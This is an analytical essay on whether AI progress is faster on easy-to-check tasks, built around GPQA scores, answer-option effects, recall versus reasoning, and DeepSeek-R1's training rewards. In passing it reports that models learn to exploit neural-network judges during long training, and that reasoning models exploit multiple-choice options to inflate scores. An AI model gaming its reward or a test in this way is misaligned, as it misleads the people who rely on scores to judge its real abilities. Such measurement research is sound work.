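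Suppose, for example, that AI improves equally fast on 1,000 tasks, half easy to check and half hard to check. Researchers turn 80% of the easy-to-check tasks into benchmarks but only 5% of the hard-to-check ones. The published record would then show 400 rising scores on easy-to-check tasks and 25 on hard-to-check ones. About 94% of the recorded successes would be on easy-to-check tasks, even though checkability had no effect on progress.

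The remedy is to compare how fast scores rise within each group instead of counting successes. That is possible even with few hard-to-grade tests, but those few may be unrepresentative. Researchers have good reason to choose tasks that experts can at least judge quickly, and models may also learn those tasks most easily.

Popularity could also affect progress itself, because developers work hardest on the tests that customers and journalists watch, and those tests are mostly easy to grade. Chess puzzles are very easy to check, but Burnham described a set on which models had made only halting progress, presumably because developers cared less about chess. If developers' attention explains the difference, some of the fast progress that people credit to checkability comes from developers choosing what to work on.

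Mathematics seems to offer a cleaner comparison because a single field includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel accepts that AI has progressed more at work such as finding counterexamples than at work such as inventing theories. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. This fits the weak thesis, but selection affects this evidence too. Mathematicians can confirm a counterexample in days but may need years to decide whether a new theory is profound, so evidence that AI can invent profound theories would arrive late even if it already could.

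### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Useful evidence has to be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Nearly all of it comes from comparing the same models on different tasks, or similar models with different training.

| What to observe | If checkable tasks improve faster | If capability grows broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on scientific work with no answer key | Much slower than on GPQA | About as fast as on GPQA |
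| Training on keyed science questions, compared with the same amount of training on mathematics | Science training raises science scores far more | Both raise science scores by similar amounts |
| Gains on GPQA questions that need calculation and on those that need judgment | Larger on calculation, which models can practise on checkable problems | Similar on both |
| Scores of models that had no reinforcement learning | Rise much more slowly | May rise nearly as fast |
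| Progress on secret tests of video games and routine office work | Faster on the games, which keep score automatically | Similar on both |

Several experiments test individual premises. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests whether GPQA questions can serve as training tasks, and *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) tests whether multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics can. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests whether mathematical training transfers to science. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests this too, along with the strong thesis, by measuring performance in open-ended conversation after training on mathematics alone.

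The secret tests are adapted from a suggestion by Burnham. If scores on two hidden and very different tests rose together, that would suggest general ability. Burnham also saw that, although keeping a test secret stops developers from training on its questions, a developer might happen to have bought training tasks that closely resemble it.

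## How much the answer options help

A GPQA score is good evidence of expert knowledge only if a model that picks the right answer could also have worked it out without seeing the options. Working scientists rarely have four candidate answers to choose from, with one known to be correct. If the options account for much of the models' scores, the rise from 39% to 96% could partly reflect better test-taking.

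### Choosing and producing

Choosing the right option is usually easier than producing an answer, and Chandak and colleagues point out that it is also easier than checking one. Anyone who can check a single answer can check all four options and choose the one that passes. But someone may be able to choose correctly only because they know that one of the options is right, which doesn't help them check an answer on its own.

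One of their examples, a question from MMLU-Pro, asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin (J/K) and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, calculated only the gas's change. That value wasn't among the ten options, so the model chose the nearest, 3.2 J/K. A test-taker who saw only the options might have chosen correctly, because the correct answer, 0, is the only one that doesn't end in "J/K".

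The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same competition mathematics problems with and without answer options, then compared the results problem by problem. Agreement between the two sets of results was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the right option for a problem it failed to solve without the options.

### Correcting for guesses

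Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With four options, a quarter of the guesses succeed, so the expected score s is p + (1 − p)/4. Solving for p gives:

p = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 95% therefore corresponds to 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or 93.3%. The top eleven models in Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond ranking scored between 93% and 96%. The correction lowers each of their scores by less than two and a half points, but it lowers the early scores by far more.

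| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| o1 | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.1% |

The correction raises the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra from 57 points to 76, because dividing by 0.75 makes every difference a third larger.

The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all four options, and partial knowledge breaks that assumption. A model that could always rule out two wrong options and then picked at random between the other two would score 50%. From that score, the formula would estimate that the model can answer a third of the questions without guessing, although it might be unable to produce any of the answers itself. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect, because they can lower a model's score on the questions it can't answer to below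 25%.

### What the options give away

Sometimes the options alone contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%. On the older MMLU, where chance is 25%, it scored 39%.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and machine-written options may be easier to tell from correct answers. In one biology question about which components of complex cells bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components and each of the other nine lists three.

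These results don't carry over directly to GPQA, whose makers took explicit steps to prevent such clues. The results also show only that the clues exist, not that models normally use them. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options, and a model that can see the question may not need the clues.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on three tests, with and without the questions, and compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the question was included, and in 15 when the models saw only the options. Making GPT-5 mini reason for longer barely raised its options-only score.

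They also read 180 of the models' written attempts to answer school science questions from the answer options alone. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that made no sense or tried to guess the missing question. When they tried to guess the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score doesn't prove cheating.

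The results on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions are more worrying. When GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered immediately, they scored about as well without the question as with it. When they reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it. Reasoning therefore made these models' scores a better measure of whether they could answer the questions.

Models differ greatly in how well they can infer the answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% on 400 legal questions when given only the options. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 1,300 tokens of reasoning and answer per question but scored 23.1%, no better than chance. Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length isn't enough to infer the answer from the options.

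### GPQA Diamond without its options

The direct test is to hide the options and grade what the model writes. Chandak and colleagues did this with 17 models on the 126 Diamond questions their annotators kept. They graded the responses by answer matching, a method whose grades had agreed closely with those of human graders on the same questions. Scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%.

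Guessing explains part of the drop. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses the rest should get a quarter of its guesses right, which would bring its score with options to 70%. The best model must have scored more than 80% with options, so guessing accounts for less than half of its drop. For a weaker model that can produce only 20% of the answers, guessing would add 20 points and could explain nearly all of its drop.

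The GPQA ranking also changed, with Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 falling and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rising. Someone choosing a model for open-ended questions could therefore pick the wrong one by relying on multiple-choice scores.

Newer models do better than older ones when the options are removed. In June 2026, Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* put Diamond questions without their options to 18 frontier models. Five language models judged each answer against the key by majority vote, and none judged its own answers. For the 11 models that had also answered the same questions with options, removing the options lowered the average score from 66% to 51% and the best score from 91% to 77%.

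*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge with six options per question, found a smaller gap. Leading models scored 78–80% with the options and 71–73% without them, and ranked in the same order both ways. The last column of the table below shows the score expected with options if each model guessed blindly on the questions it got wrong without them.

| Test | Models | With options | Without options | Predicted by guessing |
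|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Chandak and colleagues | Best of 17 | Over 80% | 60% | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond, Josef Chen | Best of 11 | 91% | 77% | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond, Josef Chen | Average of 11 | 66% | 51% | 63% |
| ORQA | Leading models | 78–80% | 71–73% | 76–78% |

In Josef Chen's comparison, guessing explains about 12 of the 15 points the average model loses without the answer options, and about 6 of the 14 points the best model loses. The rest must come from something else the options provide, or from how the free-form answers were graded.

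Medical questions show a much larger gap. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an average fall of 31.3 points over twelve models, and even the score of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell sharply. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, so it can't explain the whole fall. Medical exams also often ask for the best next step or the most likely diagnosis, and doctors could defend several answers to such a question without a list of options.

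### Do reasoning models exploit the options?

If reasoning models make more use of options than earlier models did, the 2024 jump in GPQA scores could overstate their progress. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested this on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, one of which was GPQA Diamond. They presented the questions in five main ways:

- The options without the question.
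- The question with its options.
- The question alone.
- The question alone at first, with the options added after the model had reasoned.
- A list of options that included "none of the above".

They define exploitation, E, as the accuracy that a model gains from the options beyond what guessing would give it:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the score with options, A_FT is the score without them, and k is the number of options. Rearranging the formula gives E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k], which is the score with options minus the prediction in the last column of the table above. By this measure, the best model in Chandak and colleagues' test gained more than 10 points from exploitation. Josef Chen's best model gained about 8 points, and the average model in that comparison gained about 3.

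In Raman and colleagues' own tests, models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 was an exception because it scored 77.34% without the options, so they could have added at most 23 points.

Reasoning models were also better at using the options alone, and every one of them scored higher without the question than any other model. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's chance-level score on the legal questions, and suggests that performance without the question depends a lot on how the test-makers wrote the options.

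Answer options seem to help models when they are visible during reasoning. When models had to finish reasoning before seeing the options and then choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to what they could do without the options.

A "none of the above" option tests whether a model can detect that the right answer is missing. In four-option questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with it a quarter of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chose "none of the above" in 58% of the questions where the correct answer was missing, and in only 6% of those where it was present. The model often chose a wrong answer when no right one was available, but it didn't simply favor the new option.

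*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics question. GPT-5 mini calculated the same correct value for an infinite series whether or not that value was among the options. When it was missing, the model chose the closest remaining option instead of its own result, even though the instructions allowed for there being no valid answer and the scoring penalized wrong answers. A poor score on these tests therefore isn't always a sign of missing knowledge.

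### Is the gap a grading error?

Free-form answers are harder to grade than letters, and strict grading could exaggerate how much the options help. Raman and colleagues' program rounded the key to as many decimal places as the model gave and then required an exact match. If the key was 2.89 and the model wrote 2.887, the program marked the answer wrong. With options, the same calculation would have led to the right letter. Chandak and colleagues allowed an error of up to 1%, so they would have accepted 2.887.

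Raman and colleagues tried to allow for this. They had models reason without the options, then pick a letter immediately, and gave credit if either the written answer or the letter was right. They could test only models able to pick a letter without further reasoning, including the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the second step. After subtracting what each model could get from the options alone, all but one still did better when it could see the options while reasoning. Reasoning models answered some questions correctly only when they had the options. Choosing the option closest to a wrong free-form answer explained only about 23% of these cases.

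Tests on video questions gave similar results. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), matching each free-form answer to the nearest option recovered only part of the accuracy lost without the options.

Another method avoids free-form grading. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, 2026) put five GPQA questions from the same field together, mixed their options into one list of 20 and asked models to match each question to its answer. A program can still grade the letters exactly, but a model can no longer rely on ruling out three weak options, because the list also contains plausible answers to the other four questions.

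Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% on this version, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from 65.5% to 50.8%. The first score for each model is lower than usual because the models answered with little or no reasoning. The length of the list probably didn't cause the drops. On a reading test, when the researchers filled an equally long list with irrelevant answers, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

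The method may understate how much options help, because the right answer is still on the list. On the same reading test, 82–97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, so models could usually tell which options belonged to which question. When the researchers deleted some correct answers from the GPQA lists and allowed "none" as a response, Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 38% of the questions whose correct answer was missing.

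Vague questions are a more serious problem for Josef Chen's results than for those of Chandak and colleagues, who removed such questions. If a question has many right answers, like the one about two excited states, a judge comparing answers with the key might reject a correct one. Without the options, all 18 models failed the same 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of judged answers. That number fell to three if one favorable judge was enough to pass an answer, and rose to 19 if the judges had to be unanimous. Some of these failures may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a match.

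That would make 77% too low an estimate of what the best model could produce. But those 79 questions came from a pool of 130, and the excluded ones were harder, so the score on the whole test could be higher or lower than 77%.

### When options hurt

Options don't always raise scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. One of their tests, HiToM, has stories in which characters move objects and sometimes mislead each other, and the questions ask where an object is or where a character thinks it is. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with it off.

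The researchers think this happened because reasoning models stopped following the story and searched for reasons to justify one option or another. A simpler cause may be that some responses were cut off. Where they could, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Chandak and colleagues found that models write more when they have options to consider, so removing the options could have helped by making the responses shorter.

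Gong and colleagues expect options to help in mathematics and similar subjects, where a model can test each one by calculation. The GPQA results fit that expectation. But the results on the stories suggest that subtracting a fixed number of points from every multiple-choice score is a poor way to estimate what a model can do without options.

### The level and the rise

Answer options clearly raise GPQA scores. They could explain the improvement over time only if models had become much better at using them, because blind guessing helps less as models learn more.

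Reasoning models do seem to exploit the answer options more, so some of the rise could have come from that. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose 27 points before the correction for guessing and 36 after it. If o1 gained 10 points from exploiting the options, close to the estimates for the best models in the two GPQA experiments, and GPT-4o gained none, o1 would have scored 67.3% without the options' help. That corresponds to producing 56% of the answers, against 34% for GPT-4o, which is still a gain of 22 points. If o1 gained 17 points from the options, the most that o3 could have gained in Raman and colleagues' tests, the corrected gain would be about 13 points.

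Exploiting the answer options can explain much less of the rise over the longer period. GPT-4 scored 39% with options. If the options helped it only through blind guessing, it could have produced about 19% of the answers without them, and if they helped more than that, it could have produced fewer. The best model Josef Chen tested produced 77%. If the options explained the whole rise, that figure would be about 19%, and neither strict judges nor an easier selection of questions could plausibly account for such a difference.

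Free-form scores have also risen, from a best of 60% in July 2025 to 77% in June 2026. The exact size of the gain is unreliable, because the two experiments used different models, questions and judges, and each score has a standard error of four to five points. Scores have also risen steeply on Humanity's Last Exam, where most questions have no answer options to exploit.

So models did become much better at producing answers to hard science questions, at least when there is only one correct answer and it is short. But free-form tests favor the questions that are easiest to check. When Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro for questions that can be answered without options, the numbers of law, psychology and history questions fell significantly.

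## Recall, calculation and judgment in the science questions

The argument against the checkability thesis assumes that GPQA measures expert knowledge and judgment. But science questions can be hard for different reasons. Some require recalling a fact. Others require multi-step calculation, which means applying known rules in sequence to reach the answer. Judgment means deciding how much weight to give each consideration when no rule settles the matter. The reviewers of the mouse study needed judgment to decide whether the separate rooms ruined the experiment.

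Many questions need some of each. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution to a problem about potassium chlorate, which releases oxygen when heated. A similar question might have a chemist heat 49 grams of potassium chlorate until it has released all its oxygen. The oxygen then combines with a metal that is abundant in the Earth's crust and whose oxide reacts with both acids and bases. How much of the metal does the oxygen use up?

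- Recall: two units of potassium chlorate (KClO₃) release three molecules of oxygen. The metal is aluminum, and four atoms of it combine with three molecules of oxygen.
- Calculation: a mole of KClO₃ weighs 122.5 grams, so 49 grams is 0.4 moles. That releases 0.6 moles of oxygen, which combine with 0.8 moles of aluminum. At 27 grams per mole, the answer is 21.6 grams.
- Judgment: zinc oxide also reacts with both acids and bases, and "abundant" has no exact cutoff, so the test-taker has to decide which metal the examiner means.

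The judgment here is easy, because aluminum is about a thousand times as common as zinc. Judgments in questions with an answer key almost have to be easy. Questions on which good scientists would still disagree after careful thought rarely passed GPQA Diamond's filter, which relied on experts agreeing with the key. GPQA can therefore test judgments that experts agree on, but hardly any of the contested ones that peer reviewers face.

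### Progress by subject

OpenAI's September 2024 table gives separate scores for physics, chemistry and biology. All three subjects use the same format, so a program can check answers equally easily in each. The table also includes o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
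| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |

The question counts come from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study. Weighting OpenAI's subject scores by these counts reproduces its overall scores for both GPT-4o and o1.

The last column is the fall in the error rate divided by the original error rate. In physics, that is (40.5 − 7.2) ÷ 40.5, or 82%. Blind guessing doesn't distort this ratio, because correcting for it divides both error rates by 0.75.

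Compared with GPT-4o, o1 reduced errors by twice as large a share in physics as in chemistry. On average, it got about 29 more physics questions right, 23 more in chemistry and one or two more in biology, so chemistry still contributed more than two-fifths of the total gain.

Biology has only 19 questions, too few to show much. When OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 samples, GPT-4o got 12 right, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. If o1 had removed 82% of GPT-4o's biology errors, as it did in physics, it would have got about 18 right. This suggests that biology scores improved less than physics scores, but a shortfall of four or five questions could be partly chance.

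Balachandran and colleagues ran nine models from several developers on GPQA Diamond five times each and found the same pattern. All five reasoning models did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry or biology. They also wrote the most on chemistry questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were struggling.

They suggest this is because many physics problems break down into several simple mathematical steps, whereas chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as working out how a reaction proceeds. The explanation is plausible, but they did not classify the questions to test it.

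Chemistry lagged in 2024 but caught up in less than a year and a half. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, got nine Diamond questions wrong. Even if all nine were in chemistry, it scored 90% in that subject, compared with o1's 65%. o1 had missed about 45 questions, about 12 of them in physics or biology, so at least two-thirds of the improvement since o1 must have come from chemistry.

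### Differences within chemistry

Scores in chemistry also depend heavily on the type of problem. *ScienceArena* (2026) tests models on recent science olympiads, which are competitions for school students. Models earned 78.4% of the available credit in physical chemistry, which involves a lot of calculation, but 34.7% in stereochemistry, the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. A language model sorted the questions into these fields, and some groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

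Stereochemistry questions usually have definite answers, so difficulty checking them is unlikely to explain the low score. The paper attributes the score to how the models handle molecular structure. A model that reads and writes text must track a three-dimensional object through a string of symbols, and one error can turn a molecule into its mirror image.

The reasoning behind a chemistry answer may also be harder to check than the answer itself. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can rewrite the reasoning as steps that a judge can check one at a time. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, the system certified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry.

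Of the 65 answers that the system declined to certify, 59 matched the key, and these must include at least ten of the 15 in organic chemistry. Organic chemists often have to decide which of several possible reactions will dominate, and they can't do that by following a short chain of rules. This is probably the closest GPQA comes to testing expert judgment. A developer can still use the key to reward a model for such answers.

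### Giving models the facts

One way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to give a model the necessary facts and see how much its score improves. Li and colleagues did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the main GPQA set. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through each question, then extracted the general facts, definitions and mechanisms from its reasoning. They gave the small models these statements, followed by the question.

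The researchers also made reasoning versions of both models by supervised fine-tuning on nearly a million of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions in mathematics and science.

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With reasoning training | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| With DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| With both | 54.5% | 54.7% |

The facts raised scores more than the training did: 12 points versus 6 for Qwen, and 15 versus 11 for Llama. Together, they raised scores by roughly the sum of the two gains, which suggests that they helped with largely different difficulties.

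The researchers checked the facts from 300 of the worked solutions and found none that gave away the answer. When they supplied facts from a model's own reasoning instead of DeepSeek-R1's, the scores hardly changed.

Choosing the relevant facts is also part of solving a problem. In the potassium chlorate question, being told that aluminum oxide reacts with both acids and bases would make the metal much easier to identify, even though this is a general fact that mentions nothing else in the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied facts may help by narrowing the search, whether or not the model already knew them. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of the difficulty came from missing knowledge.

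Even with the facts, both original models got more than half the questions wrong. Knowledge was a large obstacle but not the only one.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasoning training had taught the models new facts. They collected the facts that models trained only on mathematics used in their reasoning about GPQA questions, then quizzed both the original and trained models on them. The original Qwen got 72.3% right and the trained version 73.0%, while the original Llama got 70.9% and the trained version 68.9%. Yet when the original models were given facts from the trained models' reasoning, these helped them more than facts from the original models' own reasoning did. The training had apparently made the models better at recalling relevant facts they had already learned.

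This makes recall and reasoning hard to separate. A model that reasons for longer may do better partly because it remembers more.

### SimpleQA, where recall is nearly everything

At OpenAI, Jason Wei, who proposed verifier's law, helped create SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One question asks what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The answer, 2018, can't be calculated. Every question has a stored answer, so SimpleQA is about as easy to grade as GPQA. If an answer key were enough for fast progress, reasoning models should have improved about as much on SimpleQA as on GPQA.

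*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning helps on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right without reasoning and 27.9% with it, or about 9% fewer errors. On GPQA Diamond, long reasoning removed 24% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors and 31% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but reasoning seems to help less when a question depends mostly on recall.

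Surprisingly, reasoning helps even with questions that need no steps. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the repeated words "Let me think". The score still rose to 26.2%. The extra computation seems to help even when the words mean nothing, although putting the model in its reasoning mode may account for some of the gain.

Real reasoning helped further by bringing up related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Reasoning can also hurt if the facts it brings up are false. The model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions probably explain part of that difference, but a smaller difference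 remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Large models store far more facts than they can readily retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

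By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they stored but didn't directly know.

Answer options also help models recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at answering reversed questions but no worse at recognizing the right answer among four options. When the options are removed from GPQA, models may therefore lose some points on facts that they store but can't recall without a cue.

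### Reinforcement learning on trivia

A direct test of the checkability thesis would use reinforcement learning on recall questions with an answer key. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) did this with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by rewarding it for answers that matched the key. For comparison, they trained a copy to imitate the original model's successful attempts. They then gave both versions new trivia questions and several other tests.

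| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the TriviaQA score by 9.9 points and the SimpleQA score by 0.6, which could be chance. The model had plenty of room to improve on SimpleQA, since it was getting more than 96% of the questions wrong.

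On a stricter measure, which requires the exact wording of the stored answer, the SimpleQA score rose significantly, from 1.8% to 3.3%. But the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points on that measure, nearly three times as much as on the looser one, so much of the improvement was probably in how the model phrased its answers.

The training method helps explain why SimpleQA scores rose so little. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight were wrong in the same way, they scored the same and training reinforced none of them. A model that answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts would produce at least one correct answer among eight only about 4% of the time.

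Even a correct answer about one obscure fact teaches the model little about others. Learning when Pennington entered the Hall of Fame doesn't help it name the kings of Nepal, whereas practice converting grams to moles helps with thousands of chemistry problems. Reinforcement learning can improve performance on new factual questions only through skills they share with the training questions, such as how to search memory or when to trust a first guess.

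Ma and Hewitt found that the trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens compared with 94, and that the model often reached the right answer earlier rather than reasoning more deeply.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can improve access to stored facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that it helped two Qwen3 models recall common facts that they previously couldn't produce and that weren't in the training set. The paper argues that the training makes models better at finding what they already know and adds no new facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning, and attributes the improvement mainly to better recall.

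Ma and Hewitt's tiny gain on SimpleQA may not be typical of every model, because gpt-oss-20b is fairly small and may not store most of the facts that SimpleQA requires. A larger model that stores them but can't always retrieve them might gain more from the same training.

### Does GPQA test reasoning at all?

A post on the blog From the New World argues that GPQA, which developers often present as a reasoning test, measures highly specific expertise instead. Its evidence is that GPQA's makers kept their questions hard for skilled people from other fields.

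This argument shows that the questions need specialized knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough. A question can need both knowledge and reasoning, and people without the knowledge would fail it however well they reasoned. The non-experts could also search the web for as long as they liked, and most still failed, so looking up facts did not make up for their lack of understanding of the subject.

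A reader with a PhD in organic chemistry gave a good counterexample in a comment on the post. The reader discussed a question whose answer is 16 and suspected that most organic chemists with a PhD wouldn't reach that number without writing out all the mirror-image forms. Such a count requires specialized knowledge to begin and careful step-by-step work to finish.

Comparisons of reasoning effort support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort. At the high setting, which let the model reason for longer, its GPQA score rose from 63.4% to 73.9%. It gained 20.3 points on SciBench, a test of college-level science problems, but only 2.9 on their selection from MMLU-Pro. Across their collection of science tests, extra reasoning helped more on questions that involved mathematics.

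Since reasoning also improves recall, the rise in o3-mini's score alone doesn't prove that GPQA requires calculation. The larger gains on mathematical questions are better evidence that it does, and they are consistent with the early lead in physics.

"Reasoning" can also mean judgment, and models may be much worse at that than at calculation. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 11 biomedical tests, including GPQA's biology and health questions, and classified only 32.8% of the questions as needing complex reasoning. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor and is pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. To choose a treatment, a doctor has to notice that the tractor makes pesticide poisoning more likely than asthma.

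HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions. In GPQA, by contrast, reasoning models did best in physics, the subject that seems to depend most on calculation. The medical reasoning questions may have been harder, and the two kinds of question are not easy to tell apart. A medical expert who labeled 100 questions agreed with the official labels on only 79% of them.

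Thapa and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on reasoning-heavy medical questions improved scores on both kinds of question. All the training questions had answer keys, so this result shows that a key can help train some kinds of judgment, at least where experts have agreed on the right answer.

GPQA clearly tests specialized knowledge, and much of it also tests reasoning, especially calculation. The case that it measures expert judgment is much weaker, because the answer key leaves little room for disagreement and no experiment has isolated judgment within the test. Rising GPQA scores are therefore poor evidence that models have improved at judgment, the part of a scientist's work that is hardest to check.

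### Is an answer key enough?

The results by subject count against the idea that easy checking is sufficient for fast progress. Physics and chemistry answers were equally easy to grade, yet o1 improved far more in physics. A supporter of the checkability thesis could reply that OpenAI may have trained o1 on far more problems resembling physics than chemistry, but then the difference in training problems would explain the gap.

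Ma and Hewitt's experiment is harder to explain this way, because they rewarded the model directly for recall. The training removed about a quarter of the model's errors on new TriviaQA questions but less than 1% of its errors on SimpleQA, although both tests have answer keys.

Wei's claim that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify" can be consistent with this result, because a model can't answer a question about a fact it has never stored. But the claim then depends largely on which tasks count as possible to solve. His stronger claim, that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, fits the evidence less well. An answer key lets a developer reward right answers, but the model has to produce one first, and what it learns has to help with other questions.

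## Training on science questions that have an answer key

The two opposite arguments from the GPQA scores depend on whether developers rewarded reasoning models for answering questions like GPQA's. At least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, did. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the problems the company used for reinforcement learning, including about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

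### DeepSeek's questions and rewards

The science questions had four to eight options each and made up just over a quarter of about 80,000 reasoning problems. The rest were mathematics (26,000), coding (17,000) and logic (15,000). Of the science questions, 46.5% were chemistry, 30.7% biology and 15.5% physics, and the remainder covered subjects such as medicine. Chemistry's share of GPQA Diamond is almost the same, but physics makes up 43% of that test.

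DeepSeek trained on three times as many chemistry questions as physics questions. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was one of the five reasoning models that Balachandran and colleagues found to be more than 25% better at physics than at chemistry. So the number of questions with answer keys in a subject doesn't determine how well a model does in it. Training on 26,000 mathematics problems may have helped with physics, or chemistry may be harder to learn from such questions.

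DeepSeek chose its problems partly for how easily a program could check them. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It also decided against using a neural network to judge the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. For a science question, a program gave a reward of 1 if the model's chosen option matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. The model could earn a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside the required markers.

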